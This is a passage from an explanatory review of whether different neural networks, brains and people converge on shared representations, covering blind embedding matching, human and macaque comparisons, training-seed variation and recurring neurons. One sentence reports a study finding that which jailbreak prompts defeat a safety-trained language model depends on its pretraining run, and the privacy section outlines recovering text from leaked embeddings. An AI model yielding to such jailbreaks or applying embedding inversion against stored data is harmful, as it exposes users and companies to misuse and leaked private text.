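Schnaus and colleagues (2026) made further measurements on DINOv2 and two language models that may explain why GeoWarP finds the right category more easily than the right caption. They projected each model's embeddings onto their leading principal components. Ten components reproduced most of the agreement measured by CKA and by two measures that compare the order of distances, while mutual kNN needed about 100. Random subspaces needed many more dimensions.

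The researchers also divided the items into clusters and found that the arrangement of cluster centres matched much more closely across the two modalities than the arrangement of items within a cluster. Part of this difference may come from averaging, which removes noise from the centres. Still, both results fit the evidence from matched items that vision and language models share mainly coarse structure, and they explain why starting from clusters works.

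Blind matching also tends to work better when the two spaces have similar geometry. In tests on 14 pairs of data types from seven fields, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's accuracy. Two kinds of measurement on the same blood cells aligned well. Six pairs, including images and spectra of galaxies, stayed near chance, and all six had a CKA of 0.25 or less. But computing CKA requires matched items, so it can't be used to predict whether a blind match will work, and there is no reliable substitute yet.

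### Consequences for privacy

Many companies store text as embeddings so that they can search it by meaning. Jha and colleagues showed that someone who obtains only the vectors, without access to the encoder, can translate them into the space of a known encoder and then apply existing methods for recovering text. For some pairs of encoders, a language model classified the recovered text as revealing information about as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, though the reconstructions were imperfect. Keeping an encoder secret is therefore no substitute for protecting the embeddings as carefully as the original documents, especially since Dar's method needs little compute for the translation.

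## Comparisons with human concepts and the brain

The models compared so far learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, so they may agree only because their data have a common source. Because people and monkeys learn about objects in other ways, their judgments and brain activity offer a partly independent check on what the models share.

### Odd-one-out choices and brain recordings

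In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at photographs of three objects and picks the one least similar to the other two. The third object determines which similarities matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If it is wine, people may pair the wine with the milk instead.

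*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) derives a network's choice from its activations by computing the dot product for each of the three pairs and taking the pair with the largest one as the match. The human choices usually come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports 4.7 million of these choices, from 12,340 people. Random guessing would match a third of them. No model can match them all, because people disagree, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates the maximum at about 68%.

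The other main design uses a network's activations to predict brain recordings. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the benchmark Brain-Score, in which researchers fit a linear regression for each recording site in a monkey's visual cortex. They use 90% of the images to fit the regression and the other 10% to test its predictions. Studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain.

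### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, combined both designs to find out what vision models have in common. They ran 162 networks on 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 of each kind of object, and recorded the layer before the output. They then took three steps:

1. For each network, they computed the similarity of every pair of images as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two representations and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance.
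2. They approximated this table of similarities by WWᵀ. The matrix W has a row for each image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, which lists how strongly each image expresses some property.
3. They matched the 50 dimensions of each network one-to-one with those of every other network. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its 161 matches, rescaled so that the chance level, computed from shuffled images, is 0.

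A tomato might be similar to a fire engine on a "red" dimension and to a cabbage on a "food" dimension. Requiring the entries of W to be non-negative makes individual dimensions comparable, because rotating W would leave WWᵀ unchanged but would usually make some entries negative.

The universality of individual dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs on the same network agreed at about 0.84, which is a realistic maximum, so the most universal dimension reached only 64% of it. In 80% of networks, at least one dimension was in the top quarter for universality and at least one was in the bottom quarter.

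People who looked at the 64 strongest images for each of 1,059 dimensions found no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. They judged that 80% of the most universal dimensions reflected a kind of object or a concept, sometimes combined with a visual property. However, removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarities about as much as removing a universal one.

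Mahner and colleagues then looked for a cause by comparing networks that differed mainly in one respect:

| What varied | Networks | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 162 | None found (r = 0.08) |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | None found (ρ = −0.04) |
| Architecture | 64 | Not significant (p = 0.33) |
| ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 | None found (p > 0.99) |
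| Type of self-supervised training | 10 | Contrastive methods higher, not significant (p = 0.065) |
| Training with or without captions | 9 | Captions alone lower, not significant (p = 0.43) |
| Visual task, with the same images and architecture | 23 | Large (p < 0.001) |

They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The evidence supports this for size and accuracy, where the samples were large, and it counts against the idea that vision models converge as they improve. The comparisons of training methods involved too few networks to rule out sizeable effects. The training task clearly mattered, since networks trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. In a separate comparison of four networks, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.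 Universality therefore seems to require broad, object-related training, but not any particular version of it.

Networks with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting human odd-one-out choices (r = 0.76) and activity in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex (r = 0.74), a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. Because the networks were so varied, these correlations could partly reflect differences between broadly and narrowly trained ones. Comparing dimensions within each network avoids this problem. The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted IT activity better than the other half and matched more human choices (42% versus 37%). The difference is reliable but small, and both figures are far below the human ceiling.

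### Where human and machine categories differ

Models that learn from text also arrange objects in recognisably human ways. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models and from multimodal models, which also process images. They summarised the choices in 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. The resulting arrangement resembled activity patterns in brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. The paper describes the models' representations as similar but not identical to human ones.

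Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and language model ratings of about 4,400 words. Ratings from models trained only on text were close to human ratings for features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not for sensory and motor features.

Agreement also depends on how broad a distinction is. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected new odd-one-out choices at three levels. They tested vision models before and after fine-tuning them to imitate human similarity judgments:

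| Objects in the triplet | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model's score can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other because the researchers scored the model against the majority choice, which is less noisy than any one person's choice.

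Before fine-tuning, the models separated categories well but represented the relationships between broad categories poorly. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit that shared their colour, texture or background. This is compatible with the evidence that vision and language models share coarse categories, because two models can both separate animals from plants and still differ from people in which other categories they place closest to animals.

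Fine-tuning also made the models more like one another. This was almost bound to happen because they all learned from the same teacher model, which the researchers had adjusted to fit THINGS choices. Mahner and colleagues similarly found that training on human similarity judgments raised universality in eight of nine models.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether more than 40 language models group words into the same categories as people do. Their human data came from classic psychology experiments covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. When they clustered the models' word embeddings, the clusters matched the human categories well above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times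 larger.

Agreement was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers tested whether the embedding of "robin" was closer to that of "bird" than the embedding of "penguin" was. The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models trained to predict the next word. This tests only one simple way of representing typicality, and a model might express the same knowledge differently when answering a question.

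Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently categories summarise their members. They scored each grouping by

L = I(X; C) + average squared distance from an item to its category's centre.

The term I(X; C) is the number of bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. With eight items, the category gives one bit if they are split into two groups of four, and three bits if every item has its own category. Finer categories thus raise the first term but reduce the distances in the second. A lower L means a better compromise.

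The models' clusters always had a lower L than the human categories. The researchers infer that language models favour compression, whereas human categories keep detail useful for flexible reasoning. However, the comparison favours the models because the clustering algorithm, k-means, minimises the squared distances in the second term, which was never an objective of human categories. L also did not correlate significantly with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, so the result is better evidence of a difference in structure than of a defect in the models.

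### Scale, training and the brain

Gokce and Schrimpf report in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) that larger vision models and datasets kept improving the match with behaviour, while the match with neural activity levelled off. If capable models and brains were converging on one representation, the neural match should have kept improving as models got better.

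*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes four gaps between networks and brains. The first is that networks account for only about half the variance in IT neurons, roughly as much as ten years ago. Mineault also cites Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), who found that the match between networks and these neurons declines once a network's accuracy passes about 70%.

Mineault also describes a "geometry gap". Researchers can run the regression backwards and predict each network unit from the neurons. Muzellec and Kar (2026), whose work Mineault describes, found these predictions less accurate than predictions of neurons from units, which suggests that networks represent properties the brain does not. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the forward score F and the reverse score R as 2FR/(F + R),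 which penalises a large difference between them. Scores of 50% and 20% give 29%, compared with an ordinary average of 35%. A low reverse score may also arise because recordings sample few neurons and miss a property that the brain does represent.

Mineault suspects that the extra dimensions are fragile features that do not help a network generalise. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors, support this idea because they had higher reverse scores. The gap is compatible with a shared core of universal dimensions if each extra dimension carries little variance, since such dimensions would hardly affect measures dominated by high-variance ones.

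The geometric differences between networks and brains also include how variance is spread across dimensions. In the primary visual cortex of mice, the variance of neural responses along the nth largest dimension falls roughly as 1/n, and macaques show a similar pattern. If variance fell more slowly, tiny changes in an image could alter the response abruptly, and if it fell faster, the responses could represent less. Mineault argues that networks balance robustness and capacity differently from brains.

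For language, the evidence is mixed. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that they broadly support the Platonic hypothesis. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better, in one case in proportion to the logarithm of model size. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, so a regression has more variables with which to fit the brain data. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that 100 million words of training, a realistic amount for a child, gave nearly the best match. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as requests, improved the match by 6% on average in one study but had no significant benefit in another that controlled for size.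 These results are better evidence that brains and language models have something in common than that scale makes them more alike.

### Can regression tell models apart?

A more basic objection is that a flexible regression can predict brain activity from very different models. *System identification of neural systems* compared networks built from convolution, attention and other components, and found that their scores for predicting activity in macaque visual cortex had a standard deviation below 0.03. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) raises the same problem for human behaviour, where the best-fitting model may not be the right one even with very many judgments.

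Suppose a neuron's response is x₁ + x₂. One network has units that compute x₁ and x₂, and another has units that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Regression predicts the neuron perfectly from either network, although only the second has a unit with the same response. Testing on new images guards against overfitting but does not distinguish the two networks, because both predictions are correct for every image.

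*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers et al., 2023) goes further and argues that deep networks explain almost none of the findings of psychology, regardless of their prediction scores. In November 2026, Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton debated whether prediction amounts to explanation. The Transmitter covered the debate in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

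One response is to limit how many units the regression can use. In the example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent with equal variance and the regression can use only one unit, the first network explains half of the neuron's variance and the second explains all of it. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) applied such limits to real recordings, and trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from untrained ones when the regression could use very few units.

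Another reply is to require that a model match a brain as well as brains match each other, as Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) applies this standard to the mapping between model and brain, allowing only the kinds of transformation needed to map one animal's responses to another's. For people, the transformations needed may be quite restricted. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, aligned fMRI representations from different people's visual cortex using only rotations and no matched examples. Because fMRI pools the activity of many neurons, this shows a common geometry at a coarse scale but doesn't show that single cells play the same role in different people.

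Researchers can also compare networks by using them to control neurons. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Prince, Wang and colleagues used networks to design images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to 11 chosen firing rates, some far outside its usual range. Networks that had predicted ordinary responses equally well differed in how precisely their images controlled the neuron. The objection is therefore right that a high regression score does not identify the brain's code, but stricter tests can still separate the candidate networks.

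### What agreement with people adds

Agreement with human judgments is weak evidence that a model discovered a category independently, because the labels and captions it trains on already contain human categories. Agreement with macaques is more informative, since they don't learn from captions or the internet.

*Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) describes experiments in which monkeys extended the distinction between animate and inanimate things to new images but failed on categories defined by human culture. The monkeys behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. Visual experience may therefore be enough for models to learn some of the broad categories they share, while others probably come from human labels and text.

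Even this check is only partly independent, because monkeys and people inherited similar visual systems from common ancestors, and people chose the photographs and objects in these experiments. The match with macaques is still good evidence that some shared dimensions do not depend on human language. No one has tested whether a learner with a different body, different senses and different data would also learn them.

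## Training experiments that vary the seed, data, objective or size

Existing models rarely differ in only one respect. For example, a vision model trained on captions has usually also seen more images than one trained on class labels, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. The best remedy is to train models that differ only in the factor being studied, as Balestriero and LeCun did when they trained text encoders with different objectives on the same texts. Such experiments are expensive, so researchers often control for only some of the other differences.

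### Objective and training data

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, grouped existing models instead of training new ones. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday objects, satellite photographs and medical images. The pairs' similarity scores on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.756 with their scores on another. The ranking of pairs was therefore largely the same across datasets, but the scores themselves often changed.

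This consistency depended mainly on the objective. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest when one model had learned from labels and the other from captions. Size mattered less, and architecture hardly mattered. Models trained on captions were the most alike. Self-supervised models were less alike, but their ranking by similarity changed less across datasets.

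The models' objectives also varied with their training data. All the models with the largest training sets had learned from captions, and none of the caption models had trained on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues repeated the analysis with six reference models that combined three objectives with two architectures. The pattern held, which makes architecture and size unlikely explanations but does not rule out data. To test the effect of data more cleanly, they compared four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with the same four architectures trained on photographs of scenes. Similarities were more consistent among the scene-trained networks, perhaps because a narrower range of images allows fewer good solutions.

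The study also found that accurate models do not always have similar representations. Pairs of accurate models had similar representations on datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, but many pairs did not on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more clues, such as an object's background, so models can succeed in different ways.

### How much two inputs have in common

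Huh and colleagues suggested that the information two modalities share limits how closely their representations can agree. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial data. Each example had two inputs, with some features shared and others private to each input. The label depended on a fixed number of features, and the researchers varied how many of these were private to one input. To imitate a difference in format, they passed the second input through a scrambling network that lost no information. They trained a separate encoder on each input and compared the encoders' representations with CKA.

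The highest CKA between any pair of encoders fell as the label depended more on private features. Extra depth made representations more similar despite the difference in format when the label depended mostly on shared features, but it hardly helped when the label depended mostly on private ones. Deeper encoders were still more accurate in the latter case, but accuracy and similarity were no longer reliably correlated, and the correlation was sometimes negative.

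This experiment changed only the label and kept the features that both inputs shared. The result suggests that two models may represent the same information differently, even when both receive it, if their training doesn't require them to use it.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues took the captioned Wikipedia images from the original Platonic test and deleted characters from the captions or replaced pixels with noise. With 5% of the data corrupted, better language models agreed more with DINOv2, but at 25% this correlation had disappeared. However, corruption destroys shared information without adding private information. It also changed which language models performed best, since some small ones handled damaged text better than larger ones.

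In another test, they trained transformers of different depths on paired inputs. For images of digits and recordings of spoken digits, either of which is enough to identify the digit, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.94 to 0.97. For four video datasets about emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm, it ranged from −0.38 to 0.53. This fits the artificial experiment, although the datasets also differ in many other ways.

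### Size, training length and image type

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of the self-supervised vision model DINOv3 from scratch. They varied the model size, training length or image type while keeping the objective the same. They used regression to predict human brain activity from each model's activations, and scored the predictions by their correlation with the recordings.

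| Parameters | Mean correlation with fMRI recordings |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The averages are low because they include many parts of the brain that respond little to images. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, reached 0.45 at the best-predicted location. Each model in the table has about four times as many parameters as the one before, but the gain shrinks from 0.005 to 0.002. Size had a consistent but small effect, mostly in frontal regions and much less in early visual areas.

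Training mattered far more, raising the average score of the seven-billion-parameter model from 0.03 to 0.09. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of the training run. The match with early visual areas developed first, and the match with frontal regions needed much more data.

To test the effect of image type, the researchers trained three 300-million-parameter models, each on ten million images. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, but the model trained on photographs matched the brain best, even in the primary visual cortex. Some of the similarity between vision models and brains can therefore come from almost any natural images, while the rest depends on the kind of scene that people see.

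These results don't directly show whether the models became more like one another, because two models can predict the brain equally well in different ways. The longer activation vectors of larger models may explain some of the small effect of size. Since Raugel and colleagues compared one trained model per condition, the smallest differences could be partly due to the seed.

### World models with different eyes

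A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines whether learning the same environment makes such models more alike even if they receive different visual features. Each model had a fixed, pretrained image encoder and a six-layer transformer predictor that learned to forecast the encoder's next output. The predictor's design stayed the same while the encoder varied. The researchers trained the models on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze and moving a rope, and compared the predictors' internal representations by mutual kNN.

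On most tasks, predictors built on two transformer encoders, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar over ten passes through the training data to a reference predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 encoder, also a transformer. The predictor built on ResNet, a convolutional network, did not.

Some of the later agreement between predictors probably came from learning the environment, not just from their encoders, which were already somewhat similar. Agreement was usually lower between the predictors' representations after one pass than between the encoders' outputs, but it often rose again by the tenth. Over the same period, the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders. Training up to five times longer brought no steady further rise.

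Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the ResNet result to architecture. However, the ResNet model also planned worst on four of the five tasks, succeeding 26% of the time at pushing an object into place, for example, compared with 90% for the reference model. Its predictor may have differed because it learned the environment badly, which would fit the Platonic hypothesis. Testing a convolutional encoder that supports equally good planning would help separate the two explanations.

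### Same test score, different behaviour

Other experiments vary only the seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of answers on average.

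The researchers then tested the runs on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. The shortcut fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best run could not reliably tell such sentences apart, but the runs clearly differed in how much they relied on the shortcut.

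These differences correspond to a difference in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that relied on the shortcut and those that generalised better lie in separate basins, even though all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. A basin is a region of weight space within which one can move between models without a large rise in error.

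Vision models fine-tuned with different seeds can also generalize very differently. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned models to judge whether two objects were identical, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of objects. In one configuration, most seeds gave nearly 100% accuracy, but one of the five did much worse. In another, two of the five did much worse. No other configuration split this way.

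A small example shows why ordinary tests miss such differences. Suppose two features, a and b, always have the same value in the training data, and the correct output equals that value. The rules "output a", "output b" and "output their average" are all perfect on the training data and on any test set from the same source. But if a new input has a = 1 and b = 0, the three rules give 1, 0 and ½. Since all three fit the training data equally well, which one the model learns depends on the learning algorithm and the seed.

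D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Safety training does not remove such differences. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the prompts a safety-trained model fails to refuse depend more on its pretraining run than on its data.

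### Fifty pretraining runs

The seed might matter more over a whole pretraining run than in fine-tuning, which is shorter. To test this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) assembled ten runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their seed.

Accuracy and the timing of improvements were similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on tasks where the models beat chance. Both trained 410-million-parameter models and had spikes in their training loss.

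Their individual answers agreed less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, where chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two runs with similar accuracy can therefore give different answers to many questions.

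Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted probes for seven properties of text, including part of speech and sentiment. The probes' performance changed in a similar way during training in every run, which suggests that the runs acquired the same information at about the same stage. This does not show that they arranged the information in the same way, because each model had its own probe. If one run's representations were a rotated version of another's, the probes would be about equally accurate on both.

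Differences between seeds are also small compared with other differences between language models. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the KL divergence between models' predictions on 10,000 texts:

| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M with different seeds | about 0.1 |
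| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15–1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Random pairs from the same model family | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs across model families | 2.2 (median) |

The first row excludes the two unstable runs. The values are averages over ordinary text, so they barely reflect rare inputs, where McCoy and colleagues found the largest differences. Nielsen and colleagues also proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations.

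### When a lucky seed is only noise

A seed that gives higher test accuracy does not necessarily produce a better model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. With the longest training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half did only 0.02% better than average on the other.

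This is because the runs' errors on different images were almost independent. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of correctly classifying each of 1,000 test images, and all runs give the same answers on the other 9,000. If the results on the 1,000 images are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is √(1,000 × ¼)/10,000, or about 0.16 percentage points. Jordan measured 0.15. A run that gets more of these images right by chance has no advantage on a new test set.

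After correcting for this chance variation, Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points, and a variance 20 times smaller than that of test-set accuracy. The result depends on sufficient training, because after only four passes through the data, runs that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other.

The fully trained networks have almost the same true overall accuracy, but they can still differ on individual images. About 36% of them classified one particular image correctly, so two networks chosen at random would both be right or both be wrong about it only 54% of the time.

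### How both findings can hold

Jordan tested images from the same source as the training data, while McCoy and colleagues chose sentences because the training data was consistent with more than one way of handling them. Training penalises a model for doing badly on familiar inputs, which keeps overall performance similar across runs. It does much less to constrain how the model handles inputs that would distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

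The two kinds of test also differ in how errors combine. If each of n test items has the same probability p of a correct answer, and the average correlation between items across runs is ρ, then

variance of accuracy = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

With 1,000 items and p = 0.3, independent errors give a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 21 points. On ordinary images, a lucky answer to one item is almost unrelated to the answer to the next. On the swapped sentences, a model's reliance on the shortcut affects every answer in the same direction, so a larger test set won't average out the difference.

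Both findings can apply to the same model. Jordan found little genuine variation in quality among fine-tuning runs of BERT-base, the version that McCoy and colleagues used, when the test data came from the same source as the training data. This result did not hold when the test data came from a different source or when training was unstable, as it was for the larger BERT model. Trying more seeds may therefore not improve average accuracy, but researchers need to test several to learn how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs.

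### Same output, different structure

In these examples, inputs outside the training distribution can reveal the difference between runs. In a more extreme case, Kumar and colleagues compared two networks, one evolved and one trained by gradient descent, that draw the same skull pixel for pixel. The difference between them appears only when researchers examine the hidden neurons or alter parts of the network.

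The comparison varied both the algorithm and the path to the solution, so it does not isolate a cause. The evolutionary search had no fixed goal, while gradient descent aimed directly at the finished picture. Researchers could separate these explanations by using gradient descent to train a network through the same series of intermediate pictures, or by running an evolutionary search that aims at the skull from the start.

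## Individual neurons that recur, from edge detectors to language models

Researchers can also compare hidden neurons one at a time. This is a stricter test than comparing geometry, because individual axes must match as well as the overall shape of the representations.

### Edge and colour filters

The clearest case is the first layer of networks that process photographs. Each neuron there applies a filter, a small grid of weights, to one patch of the image after another. After training, many of these filters look like a few blurred stripes. A Gabor function, which is a wave that fades with distance from its centre, describes them well:

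g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ).

Here σ sets the size of the striped area, λ the width of the stripes and φ their position. This formula gives vertical stripes, and rotating the filter gives other orientations. The filter's output is large where the image has an edge or stripes of matching orientation and width, and small where the image is uniform.

Other first-layer filters respond to colour. The developers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, split its first layer into two groups to fit the network onto two processors. *Branch Specialization* describes how one group learned mainly black-and-white Gabor filters and the other mainly colour detectors. The developers reported the same division in every training run. Olah and colleagues say it is widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer.

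The likely reason is the statistics of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar but change abruptly at the edges of objects. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested what an algorithm would learn if it had to describe patches of natural photographs with as few components as possible. Their method, sparse coding, approximates a patch I as a sum of learned components bᵢ with weights aᵢ, by minimising

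‖I − Σ aᵢbᵢ‖² + c Σ S(aᵢ).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and S penalises weights that differ from zero. Sparse autoencoders make a similar trade-off. Olshausen and Field's algorithm used no labels and no task, but the components it learned were small, oriented and striped, much like Gabor filters. They also resembled the responses of simple cells, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had discovered in the primary visual cortex of cats decades earlier.

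Such different systems probably share these filters because the filters suit natural images. But sparse coding does not fully explain why classifiers learn them, since AlexNet's training did not explicitly reward sparse activations.

### Curves and changes in texture

In later layers, researchers first have to establish what a neuron detects before they can look for it in other networks. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors, a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Four of their seven tests examined the neurons' responses:

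- Images optimised from random noise to activate a neuron contained curves.
- The photographs that activated it most also contained curves at the expected orientation.
- It responded to artificial curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation took over.

The other three tests used the network's weights. The first showed how earlier neurons combine to detect a curve, and the second showed how later neurons use the result. In the third, curve detectors with hand-written weights behaved much like the originals.

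*Curve Detectors* examines one of these neurons more closely. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To rule this out, the researchers visualised which features in the previous layer contributed to each response, and found curves. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. Clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata missed. However, the neuron was not robust. Barely visible changes to an artificial curve could alter its response by several standard deviations.

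High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Later layers use them to find object boundaries. Researchers had not expected these detectors, so they are less likely than curve detectors to reflect what researchers hoped to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports 15 of these neurons in InceptionV1, verified with optimised images, photographs and artificial patterns. It also identifies counterparts in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In all four networks, the detectors are 29–33% of the way through the layers.

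Olah and colleagues found both families in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet compared networks systematically. A few striking examples cannot show what proportion of features recur, and Olah and colleagues left open whether these low-level features were "the exception or the rule".

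They also warned that correlated neurons need not detect the same thing. A neuron for fur and a neuron for dogs' bodies, for example, would often activate together. The best evidence would therefore also show that similar weights connect the corresponding features, which requires comparing circuits.

### Matching every neuron in a layer

Li and colleagues had already attempted a systematic comparison in 2015. They recorded the activations of every neuron in their four networks, which were similar to AlexNet, on the ImageNet validation images. For neurons u and v in the same layer of two networks, they computed the correlation

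r(u, v) = average of (u − ū)(v − v̄) / (σᵤσᵥ),

where ū and v̄ are the neurons' mean activations and σᵤ and σᵥ their standard deviations. Correlation ignores differences in scale, which are harmless for ReLU neurons.

They matched neurons in two ways. In many-to-one matching, each neuron in the first network is paired with its best counterpart in the second, even if another neuron has the same counterpart. One-to-one matching uses each neuron only once and maximises the total correlation. Suppose the correlations are:

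| | Neuron B1 | Neuron B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Neuron A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Many-to-one matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because 0.9 + 0.3 is greater than 0.2 + 0.8. A2 then appears to have a poor match, although B1 is similar to it. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when one network uses, say, six neurons to represent faces and the other uses five.

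Both methods matched many neurons to the same partner. But the share of neurons with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 rose from 17% in the first convolutional layer to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Even the first layer differed between networks, since two networks can both learn Gabor filters but with somewhat different orientations and stripe widths.

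Some neurons with no one-to-one match in the other network matched a small group of neurons instead. Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from the neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The map used an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the second layer, it was nearly as accurate as a map trained without the penalty. Small groups of neurons in the two networks thus covered much the same features but divided them differently among individual neurons.

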